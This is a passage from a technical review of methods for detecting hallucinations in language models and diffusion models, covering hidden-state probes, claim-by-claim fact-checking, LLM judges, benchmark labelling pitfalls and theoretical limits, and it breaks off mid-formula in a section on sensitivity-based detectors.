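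Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue for simpler probes. They averaged the hidden states of factual and hallucinated examples separately, and found that most of the signal lay along the line between the two averages. When they removed that direction, detection fell to chance. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs. Their own method fits such a probe to each layer, keeps the five best layers and averages their predictions. Setting it up takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 labelled examples.

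A trained probe takes almost no extra computation to run, because the model already produces the hidden states as it writes its answer. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, ran probes on compressed models with a single inexpensive 8 GB graphics card. However, the user needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial systems, and a new model generally needs a new probe.

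Rathmayr and colleagues avoid this restriction by reading the hidden states of a separate "observer" model, which receives the source documents, the question and the finished answer, and generates no text. Their probe averages the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer, reduces the average to 512 numbers and applies a logistic regression. They trained it on 15,090 answers in which people had marked every unsupported passage. Because the probe needs only the answer's text from the generating model, it works for any such model, including closed ones. On a data-centre GPU, a check took 60 milliseconds with the smallest observer and 198 with the largest.

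A probe's labels determine what it detects. Rathmayr and colleagues trained theirs to detect whether the supplied documents support an answer, so it would pass an answer that repeats a mistake in those documents. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA to separate true statements from false ones, but they deliberately chose facts that should appear in the language model's training text. If a fact was not in that text, the model's hidden state may contain nothing that indicates whether a statement about it is true.

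Probes can catch some errors that repeated sampling misses. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, the probes in *The Confidence Manifold* reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. This makes sense because the training labels add outside information about which answers are wrong. But like other trained classifiers, probes can fail on a new subject. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two sets of questions and tested them on a third, most did little better than guessing.

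### Checking claims against evidence

Fact-checking compares an answer with outside documents. The early example is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed for biographies. A language model first splits the text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. For each fact, the system retrieves passages from Wikipedia and gives them to a language model, which answers whether the fact is true or false. The final score is the share of facts that the source supports:

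f(y) = (number of supported facts in y) / (number of facts in y)

Splitting sentences into separate facts matters because a sentence can be partly right. In biographies written by ChatGPT, the average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Errors in splitting a text into claims would carry over into every later step, but current models seem to do it well. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 extracted claims by hand. Only one misstated the original text, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding sentences. For example, searching for "He won the award in 1998" is useless unless "he" is replaced with a name. VeriFact and DnDScore, two of the successors described in *ElementCheck* (2026), therefore rewrite claims to include the missing context.

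Ideally, a checker would separate claims that the evidence supports, claims that it contradicts and claims that it leaves undetermined. FActScore merges the last two as "not supported". Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from Perplexity AI, a system that searches the web before answering. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted the claim. In seven more, they could identify the problem only by reading a whole page, often because it lacked a fact that it should have included. For instance, the system listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither the page on Faye nor the page on the film mentioned the other. These omissions are good evidence of an error only if Wikipedia's cast lists are complete.

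Many checkers, including the one in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), still use two labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. The extra labels help a reader decide what to do next, such as finding a better source for an unverifiable claim or correcting a non-factual one.

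Checkers also differ in how they combine the verdicts. If 34 of 35 claims are supported, FActScore gives the text 97%. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), which checks answers against a supplied set of documents, would flag the whole answer because of the one unsupported claim. A percentage is useful for comparing models, but someone relying on an answer would probably want the stricter rule.

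Fact-checking requires only the text and a source, not access to the model. It is expensive mainly because a text can contain many claims, and each must be checked separately against evidence. The biographies in Min and colleagues' study contained 26 to 41 claims on average, and paying people to check them cost about $4 per biography.

Recent systems search less. SAFE, an early successor to FActScore, sends web queries for every fact. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single agent to split the answer into claims, rate its confidence in each one and group the claims by the person or thing they concern. If the agent has high confidence in every claim in a group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches for that group and can use one result for several claims. The 1,447 example runs used to train it contained 19,334 verdicts, about 13 per run, and far fewer searches. However, the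 agent is likely to have high confidence in a widespread misconception, so it may skip the search where it would have been most useful.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* saves on verdicts instead. It represents the question x, the claim c and each retrieved document d as vectors, and scores the claim by

R(c) = max over d of [sim(x, d) · sim(c, d)]₊,

where sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors and [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. A claim scores highly if some document is close to both the question and the claim. A language model labels claims only while the system is setting its threshold, and new answers need just the similarity score. But similarity is weaker evidence than support. A claim with one wrong digit may be almost as close to the document as the correct claim.

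Fact-checking can catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time, but its results depend on the source it checks against. A claim that repeats a mistake in the source will pass, and a true claim about an obscure person may fail because nobody has written about it. FActScore also assumes that the facts it checks are not open to debate and that its source does not contradict itself.

The checker also cannot penalise omissions, because it only examines what the text contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Every statement in it is accurate, but it describes how she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen.

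Text from a model that can use a search engine still needs a separate check. Only 71.5% of the facts in biographies written by Perplexity AI, which uses search, were supported by Wikipedia. Citations did not indicate accuracy either, since about 36% of supported sentences and about 38% of unsupported sentences had one.

### A second model as judge

The easiest check to set up is to ask a language model whether the answer is correct. This can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. In a method called P(True), the model is given several of its own sampled answers, then its main answer, and is asked whether the main answer is true or false. The score is the probability it assigns to "true". Farquhar and colleagues used a version with up to 20 solved examples in the prompt.

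A judge model needs only text and can account for things a fixed formula leaves out, such as misleading emphasis. The basic version requires one extra model call, though a strong judge may cost more per call than the model it checks.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) points out that a model used as a judge can also hallucinate. If two models learned the same misconception from similar training data, one will approve the other's mistake. In experiments by Min and colleagues, giving the judge evidence brought its estimate much closer to that of human checkers. When ChatGPT judged facts from InstructGPT's biographies without any documents, it accepted so many that the estimated score was 82%, compared with 42.5% from human checkers. With passages from Wikipedia in the prompt, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 47.6%.

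Small judges have further problems. In Cherif's tests on short answers from small models, the judge tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four observer models whether any part of an answer lacked support in the documents. The smallest hardly ever answered Yes. All four were much worse at detecting unsupported content than a probe on the same model's hidden states, so the activations evidently contained information that the models' answers did not reflect.

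One solution is to train a judge for a narrower task. LettuceDetect, for example, is a small classifier that marks the words in an answer that the source documents do not support. It runs in tens of milliseconds. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, such classifiers rely on surface evidence and can miss invented statements that are fluent.

The other methods also rely heavily on judges. SelfCheckGPT uses one to compare passages, semantic entropy uses one to group answers, and FActScore uses one to assess the evidence. These tasks are easier because the judge is given both texts and does not need to supply the facts. Still, the judge's mistakes make the detector wrong, as in the BSkyB launch date example.

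### Costs for a single biography

The table compares how much work each method takes to check a biography with 8 sentences and 35 claims, about the average for ChatGPT in Min and colleagues' study. The row for semantic entropy assumes one question per claim, and more questions would take more work.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work for the biography |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, Yes-or-No version | Text, and the ability to query the model again | 20 new biographies and 160 Yes-or-No questions |
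| Semantic entropy, claim by claim | Text, and the ability to query the model again | Splitting the text, 35 questions, 105 short answers and the comparisons of meaning |
| Probe on the generating model | Hidden states | Almost none |
| Probe on an observer model | Text and source documents | One pass through the observer |
| Fact-checking without shortcuts | Text and a source to search | Splitting the text, 35 searches and 35 verdicts |
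| Judge | Text | One call to a model |

Someone who has only a finished document, and does not know which model wrote it, cannot use either of the sampling methods.

Some systems try to save money by choosing a detector for each input. Cherif's system chooses based on features of the question and answer, which cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of accuracy. Rathmayr and colleagues tried running LettuceDetect first and sending only the uncertain cases to their probe, but they chose to run both on every answer and average the scores because that was more accurate.

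## How far can text detectors be trusted?

Published scores for text detectors range from no better than guessing to nearly perfect, sometimes for the same kind of detector on the same benchmark. Much of the difference comes from how researchers build their tests, especially from how they decide which answers are wrong and from whether the model itself wrote those answers.

### Labels from word overlap

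Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many studies label answers automatically by comparing each one with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Precision is that sequence's share of the answer, recall is its share of the reference, and F1 combines the two. Researchers often count an answer as hallucinated if its F1 is below 0.3.

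Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is the city of Paris". Only one of the nine words matches, so precision is 1/9 and recall is 1:

F1 = 2 · (1/9 · 1) / (1/9 + 1) = 0.2

The measure labels this correct answer a hallucination because it is a full sentence. It can also miss a wrong answer. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "1 October 1989" shares two of its three words and scores 0.67.

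*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much such labels distort detectors' scores. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from three standard sets. The study labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with a language model that judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Three people who assessed 200 of Mistral's answers agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of the language model's. Both methods flagged 96% of the answers that the people considered wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

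Most detectors scored lower with the judge's labels. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's words were according to its own probabilities, fell the most. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop, though the study reports it as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Semantic entropy changed less. Averaged over the three sets, its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and rose from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama.

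Answer length explains part of the inflation. ROUGE-L tends to label long answers as wrong, so a detector that responds to length appears to detect hallucinations. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states vary among sampled answers, had a correlation with length of 0.83 on one model and 0.89 on the other. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times added no information but raised a detection score from 0.852 to 0.964.

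Even with the better labels, wrong answers tended to be longer. When the prompt included a few example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, reached 0.77 for Llama but was only slightly better than length for Mistral, at 0.73. Length is not a dependable detector, though. Lee and colleagues found that it scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on three other benchmarks.

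The judge's labels are also flawed, because the study counted refusals as hallucinations. If a hallucination must contain a false claim, "I don't know" is not one, and a detector should get no credit for flagging it.

### Answers supplied by the benchmark

Many benchmarks supply a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, so the model under test does not have to write anything. This gives researchers equal numbers of each and saves them from labelling new answers. It also lets a detector succeed by using differences in wording between the correct and incorrect answers.

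*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested how well hallucinations can be detected from wording alone, using a baseline that compares only the words of the supplied answers and has no access to the model. The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark whose answers were generated by ChatGPT. It scored 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A detector that does no better than this baseline may be picking up only wording.

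One study tested 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B with six benchmarks. It also tested 11 other models, but with only a few of the methods and two benchmarks. One of the methods was the researchers' own probe, DRIFT, which feeds the differences between hidden states from four layers into a logistic regression. DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions.

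Aiersilan also used supplied answers, and the probes in that study scored 0.90 to 1.00 on four benchmarks. A much simpler signal, how widely the model's first layer spread its attention, did nearly as well on HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 depending on the model. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the evidence when the evidence supports the answer. But the first layer processes little beyond the words themselves, so a difference in wording seems at least as likely an explanation.

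In the same study, no sampling detector had an AUROC above 0.541, but this result is almost no help in judging their quality. A sampling detector generates new answers from the question and does not use the supplied one, so the correct and hallucinated answers to a question get the same score, apart from random variation. Because every hallucinated answer is paired with a correct one, the AUROC is about 0.5 however good the detector is. Aiersilan makes the same point and does not treat the result as an inherent weakness of sampling.

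False statements supplied to a model can also be easier to recognise than the model's own errors. A competent model would almost never write Azaria and Mitchell's false statement about the atomic number of hydrogen. When a model hallucinates, it has usually given the false statement a fairly high probability, often because it had not learned a better answer. A probe that recognises supplied errors may therefore miss the ones the model produces itself.

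Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Their probes are among the best reported in 2026, with an average AUROC of 0.952 for the best single layer and 0.954 for several layers combined. They had good reasons to think their probes detected more than style. Length alone was a poor predictor, and in one model, pushing the hidden states further along the hallucination direction made answers less truthful, while removing that direction made them more truthful.

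Lee and colleagues then ran a small pilot with 817 examples from TruthfulQA. On answers supplied to the model, a probe separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.943. When they applied the direction from those answers to text the model had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The direction that separated true from false in the model's own text was almost at right angles to the direction from the supplied answers, with a cosine of −0.095.

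The pilot suggests that anyone deploying a probe should train it on answers from the deployed model. It does not show that probes fail on a model's own answers, because it reused a direction instead of training a new probe. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to supplied pairs.

### Answers that models write freely

Two of the six benchmarks in *PARALLAX* contain answers that Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as freely generated. On one of them, HaluBench, DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA, an older probe by Azaria and Mitchell, scored 0.911. Both averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, scored only 0.54 on the main model.

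These results are good, but they may partly depend on wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say their text baseline performs at chance on freely generated answers, yet it scores 0.77 on HaluBench in their results table. The labels also come from an automatic judge, so a probe could be learning some of that judge's labelling tendencies.

In the other benchmark, RAGTruth, systems wrote answers from source documents and human experts marked the hallucinations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, including both successful probes. They used 500 answers, split 153 to 347 between the two classes. Even if all 500 counted towards the score, a detector that guessed would often score between about 0.45 and 0.55, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

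The table in *PARALLAX* has two exceptions to that range. PRISM, which adds a prompt about truthfulness before reading the hidden states, scored 0.39. A method that measures how hidden states vary over ten sampled answers scored 0.78, which would be a substantial success. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Another pair of tables gives DRIFT two different scores, 0.55 and 0.89, on the same medical benchmark. The paper's broad pattern is therefore more reliable than any single figure, and it would be premature to call RAGTruth unsolvable.

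Detection was difficult partly because the models gave their hallucinations almost the same probability as their supported statements. On RAGTruth and TruthfulQA, the average log-probability per token differed by less than 0.01 nats. The probes may also have had too little training data. An 80/20 split left about 400 labelled answers for training, and DRIFT represents each answer with 49,164 numbers. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled answers for their observer probe.

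Probes also transferred badly between benchmarks. In a separate experiment, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 there, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. One trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it usually rated correct answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. Lee and colleagues found that the hallucination directions from their three benchmarks were nearly at right angles, and suggest that different kinds of hallucination leave different traces in the hidden states.

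The table gathers the AUROC figures by where the answers came from. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Test | Source of the answers | Supervised probe | Sampling detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan, four benchmarks | Supplied by the benchmark | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.54 at best |
| Lee and colleagues, three benchmarks | Supplied by the benchmark | 0.95 | – |
| Lee and colleagues, pilot | Written by the model | 0.48, reusing a direction from supplied answers | – |
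| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluBench | Classed as freely generated | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu, RAGTruth | Written from source documents | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, three question sets | Written by the model | – | 0.73 to 0.77 (semantic entropy) |

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 raises many false alarms. Suppose the scores of hallucinated and correct answers follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations will also flag about 27% of the correct answers. If one answer in ten is hallucinated, the detector will flag 90 hallucinations and about 240 correct answers in every 1,000. With an AUROC of 0.73, catching the same 90% would mean flagging about two thirds of the correct answers. Such a detector can still help decide which answers a person should check first, but it is a poor basis for rejecting answers automatically.

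### Why scores from different benchmarks do not compare

SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval in *PARALLAX*, whereas Aiersilan's probes, which use the same method, scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval's question-answering set. A survey could report either number as "SAPLMA on HaluEval", but the two studies used different models and arranged the prompts differently. Aiersilan placed the supporting evidence before the question and showed the model one answer at a time, while *PARALLAX* describes prompts that contain both answers.

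Belikova and Rykov argue in *Mycelium* that a score always belongs to a detector and a benchmark together. They write the score of detector d on benchmark B as

S(d; B) = E[ μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) ],

where the average runs over the benchmark's examples, ℓ is the benchmark's label and μ is its metric. The predicted label ℓ̂ is the detector's output after conversion into the form that the benchmark requires, for example by setting a threshold or combining the verdicts on several claims. Changing the benchmark can change every part of this formula except the detector.

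Benchmarks for text detectors differ in provenance, typology and granularity. Provenance is where the errors came from. RAGTruth collects errors that models made in normal use, PsiloQA provokes errors by withholding the context needed to answer, and HaluEval has a model write wrong answers on purpose. Typology is the set of error types that the labels distinguish. Some benchmarks have one label for all hallucinations, while RAGTruth separates contradictions of the source from unsupported additions. A detector that finds only contradictions could do well on a benchmark where they are common and badly on one where most errors are additions. Granularity is the unit that receives a label, such as a whole answer, a claim or a span of words.

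A detector's score can depend heavily on the granularity of the benchmark. In one illustration, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words, entities or sentences, and on the metric used for each.

Belikova and Rykov also tested how the choice of metric affects scores, using 154 texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated words. People often disagreed about where an error began and ended. One might mark "in Vienna in 1874" and another just "1874". Belikova and Rykov treated one person's marks as a detector's output and compared them with everyone else's combined. In 376 cases, the first person's marks lay entirely inside the region the others had marked. A metric that requires identical boundaries gave these cases an average score of 0.03, and one that measures overlapping characters gave them 0.50. Their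 own metric, which checks only whether the prediction lies inside the marked region, gave them 1.00.

They point out that their metric is easy to exploit, since marking a single character inside each hallucinated region covers about 3% of the hallucinated text and still gets a perfect score. They therefore recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap. A fair comparison of two detectors requires the same answers, labels and metric, so the comparisons within *PARALLAX* or *The Illusion of Progress* are more informative than a list of each method's best published score.

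### Why training produces errors

The tests so far concern particular models and detectors, but theorists have also tried to establish what any model or detector could do. The bound on birthday facts by Kalai and colleagues is a special case of a broader result that relates generating valid text to the simpler task of classifying text as valid or not.

They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts V and errors E, and assume that the training data contain no errors. Let p be the distribution of the training data and p̂ the model's distribution. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E. Now consider a test in which half the texts come from p and half are errors chosen uniformly at random from E. One can use the model as a classifier by calling a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of texts that this classifier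 gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probabilities that p̂ and p assign to A, the set of texts above the threshold.

The inequality follows from the two ways in which the classifier can fail:

- It can accept an error. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time.
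- It can reject a valid text. The share of training text that it rejects is at most δ plus the probability that the model gives to everything below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has at most 1/|E|, and the rest belongs to errors.

The two shares add up to twice the classifier's error rate, because each kind of text makes up half of the test. Their sum is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

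For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The middle term in the version of the theorem for prompted models is therefore 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong 20% of the time and δ is 0.01, the model must err at least 38% of the time.

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after initial training, which minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. If the model gave A too much or too little total probability, scaling the probabilities of the texts in A up or down would reduce this average, so training tends to correct the total. Later training with other objectives can increase δ.

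For this reason they regard hallucinations as inevitable only for models that have had just their initial training. A program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as measured by δ. Their claim is narrower than the inevitability asserted by Cossio and by Li and colleagues, and it rests on assumptions that can be checked.

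Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right had a higher expected score than a refusal. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before answering, and telling the model about the penalty. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. Detector tests that count refusals as hallucinations have a similar fault.

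The inequality does not limit how well a separate detector can work, because it concerns a classifier that uses only the model's own probabilities. The errors in the inequality are also chosen at random, so they resemble the easy errors in supplied pairs. This classifier would accept the errors that the model is most likely to generate, because they have high probabilities.

### Learning from correct examples alone

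Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask what a detector can learn from examples. In their model, a "language" is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. The detector has a countable list of candidate languages, one of which, K, is the truth. An adversary reveals the statements of K one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal all of them. The language model's output is a set G, which hallucinates if it contains anything outside K. At every step, the detector can check whether particular statements belong to G or to particular candidates, and then classifies G as hallucinating or not. It succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite number of steps, all its verdicts are correct.

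Their first theorem is that a detector can succeed for a given list of candidates if and only if some algorithm can identify K in the limit from the same examples.

Once an algorithm has identified K, the detector can go through all possible statements in order and look for one that is in G but not in K. Conversely, if a detector exists, it can be used to identify K by treating each candidate language as a model's output. Examples of true statements eventually rule out every candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector eventually flags every candidate that contains something outside K. The first candidate on the list to pass both checks is K.

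In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that identification is possible exactly when each candidate Lᵢ has a finite "tell-tale", a set of statements from Lᵢ that no other candidate contained within Lᵢ includes in full. Without one, a learner who guesses Lᵢ can never be sure that the true candidate isn't a smaller one.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their framework with whole numbers. Let Lᵢ be the multiples of i, and let K be L₂, the even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even. A model that outputs the multiples of 3 hallucinates, because some of them, such as 3, are odd.

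They say that no detector exists for this list, but Angluin's condition shows that one does. The number i is a tell-tale for Lᵢ, the set of multiples of i. Any Lⱼ that contains i must have j dividing i, so it contains every multiple of i and cannot be strictly smaller than Lᵢ. Taking the greatest common divisor of the examples so far also works in practice. Suppose K is the set of even numbers and the adversary reveals 12, then 30, then 8. The greatest common divisor goes from 12 to 6 to 2, and it stays at 2 because every later example is even. While it is 6, the detector would wrongly flag the multiples of 4, since 4 is not a multiple of 6. From the third example on, the detector has the right K and can judge any G.

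One list that defeats every detector consists of the set of all whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. Suppose a model outputs all the whole numbers. It never hallucinates if K is also all the whole numbers, but it hallucinates once if K leaves out 7. After any finite number of examples without a 7, the detector cannot tell whether 7 is outside K or the adversary has not revealed it yet. The list fails Angluin's condition because the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, since any finite set of examples also fits one of the smaller candidates.

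In their second theorem, Karbasi and colleagues prove that labelled wrong examples make detection possible for every countable list. The adversary now reveals every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a statement in G labelled false. In the example, the label "7: false" is enough for it to do so.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The theorem shows that labelled errors can supply information that correct examples cannot, and the success of supervised probes on HaluBench fits with that. But the method in the proof only looks up statements that already have labels, whereas a probe must generalise to new ones. In physics a solver can supply such labels, but it has to be run for each one.

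### What limit results leave out

A detector succeeds "in the limit" if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it makes first. One that gives a trillion wrong verdicts and then only right ones succeeds, while one that is right 99.9% of the time forever fails. Each verdict also applies to the model as a whole. Under the definition, a model hallucinates whether it makes one false statement in a billion or is wrong half the time, and a detector gets no credit for distinguishing these cases. A filter could therefore remove most of a model's errors and still fall short of the theorem's standard.

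*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) addresses this gap for generators. It builds on a 2024 theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, which shows that, for any countable list of languages, an algorithm can learn from correct examples to generate new true statements with only finitely many errors. Real models keep making errors, so the paper allows errors to continue forever and bounds their rate instead. If W_t is the set of steps up to t at which the output was wrong, the rate is the limit superior of |W_t|/t, roughly the highest level to which the fraction of errors keeps returning.

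An algorithm that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making mistakes, but its long-run error rate is zero because it has made only about √t mistakes by step t. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that some collections of languages can be generated with a given error rate but no lower. These collections are all uncountable, so the result does not predict the error rate of any actual language model.

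Under Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, generating true statements is easier than detecting false ones, while Kalai and colleagues find that generating is at least as hard as classifying. These results are compatible because they assume different generators and classifiers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is allowed to keep to a tiny, safe part of the language. The inequality by Kalai and colleagues applies to a model that tries to match the whole distribution of its training text, and their classifier has labelled errors to learn from.

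The detection theorem also assumes that every label is correct. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong. Wrong labels are common in practice. In the study in *The Illusion of Progress*, about a quarter of the answers that the judge labelled as hallucinated were correct according to human checkers.

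## How are hallucinations detected in images and other continuous outputs?

Most hallucination detectors for diffusion models look for irregularities in how the model produced the output, because an image contains no separate claims to fact-check. Many build on Aithal and colleagues' 2024 explanation of why these models hallucinate.

### Samples between the clusters

For a single Gaussian with centre μ and standard deviation σ, the score s(x), the gradient of the log density, is (μ − x)/σ², a pull towards the centre that grows with distance. For a mixture of equally wide Gaussians, it is

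s(x) = (m(x) − x)/σ²,

where m(x) is the average of the centres, weighted by how likely x is to have come from each.

In the experiment by Aithal and colleagues with numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, σ is 0.05. Halfway between 1 and 2, m(x) switches abruptly from one centre to the other. The score changes from about −189 at x = 1.49, a strong pull towards 1, to about +189 at x = 1.51, a strong pull towards 2. The training data contain essentially nothing at 1.5, because it is ten standard deviations from both centres.

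A neural network has trouble learning such a sudden jump. When Aithal and colleagues compared the learned score with the true one, they found that the network had smoothed the jump into a gradual slope during roughly the last 20 of 1,000 denoising steps. The consequence is easiest to see in the predicted clean sample, the model's estimate at step t of what the final output will be:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

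Here ε_θ is the noise the network predicts. Near the end of the process, x̂₀ should be about 1 if x_t is below the midpoint and about 2 if x_t is above it. The network's estimate instead rises gradually from 1 to 2. A sample that drifts into the middle may therefore get a prediction of 1.4, and the sampler moves it there. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

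They tested the explanation by running the sampler with the true score instead of the network's, and no samples appeared in the gaps. With the learned score, more training data or more denoising steps reduced the number of stray samples. Fewer strays also appeared between 2 and 3 when they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, strays appeared only between nearest neighbours.

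Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, varied the smoothness directly. They penalised large weights in the network, which made the learned score smoother, and more samples landed between the clusters. Training on fewer examples had the same effect. They also prove that at a distance δ from a dense region, the model's density is at least

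C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2),

where C is the lowest model density on the edge of that region, S is the largest size of the learned score and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes. A network that can only learn small values of S and L must therefore put some probability where there are no data. The converse does not follow. A large L makes this lower bound tiny, but the actual density could still be much higher.

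The evidence is weaker for images. Averaging an image that has a square at the top with one that has a square at the bottom gives two grey squares, but the hallucinated images contain two proper ones. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. In their two-dimensional map of one layer, the images with two squares lie between the two ordinary kinds, but this is only suggestive because such maps can distort distances. For hands with six to eight fingers, they argue mainly by analogy with the repeated shapes. On the hands data, however, Bhosale and colleagues found that errors in the learned score explained 44% of the variation in hallucinations (R² = 0.44). Smoothing is probably part of the cause, but much of the variation could have other causes.

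### Variance along the sampling path

If a sample ends up on the slope between two clusters, small changes in x_t produce large changes in x̂₀. The predicted clean sample should then keep moving late in the process, when it would normally have settled. Aithal and colleagues turned this into a detector. Over a window of n denoising steps, they compute

V = (1/n) · Σ (x̂₀⁽ᵗ⁾ − mean of x̂₀)².

Suppose three successive predictions are 1.3, 1.6 and 1.5. Their variance is about 0.016. For a sample that has settled, with predictions of 2.01, 2.00 and 2.00, it is about 0.00002. For images, the detector computes the variance for each pixel and averages over all pixels. The sampler calculates x̂₀ at every step anyway, so the check needs almost no extra computation if the user stores these predictions. To check an existing image, one can add noise to it and predict x̂₀ at several noise levels, but this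 requires new runs of the network.

The detector did well on artificial data. It removed 95% of the hallucinations from the one-dimensional data while keeping 98% of the good samples. It removed 96% from the grid and 95% from the images of shapes, keeping 95% of the good samples in both cases. In a related experiment, about 5% of the generated shape images were hallucinated. At that rate, a batch of 7,500 would contain 375 hallucinations, and the detector would discard 356 of them along with 356 good images. Losing that many good images is tolerable when generating replacements takes little compute.

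Aithal and colleagues labelled about 130 generated images of hands by eye. Of these, 88 had five fingers and 40 had too many or too few. The detector removed 80% of the bad hands and kept 81% of the good ones, which would cut the share of bad hands from about 31% to 10%. This is useful, but the remaining images would still need checking.

The right window varies between datasets. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 steps for the one-dimensional data, the last 20 for the grid, and steps 850 to 700 (counting down from 1,000) for the shapes, because those images settle much earlier. Someone with a new generator would need labelled examples to find a good window.

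They also used the detector to clean training data. When they repeatedly trained a model on its predecessor's output, hallucinations accumulated from one generation to the next. Filtering by variance slowed this accumulation more than discarding samples at random did. Variance can therefore help improve a dataset even when it is unreliable for judging single images.

### Sensitivity to small shifts

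The same instability should be visible without following a sample over time. In the one-dimensional example, the size of the score falls from 189 to zero and rises to 189 again between x = 1.49 and x = 1.51, so a tiny shift makes a large difference. In 2025, Tian, Jin and colleagues, in *RODS*, built a detector on this idea. At each denoising step it calculates

H(x) = ‖∇‖v(x + δ)‖ − ∇‖v(x)‖‖,

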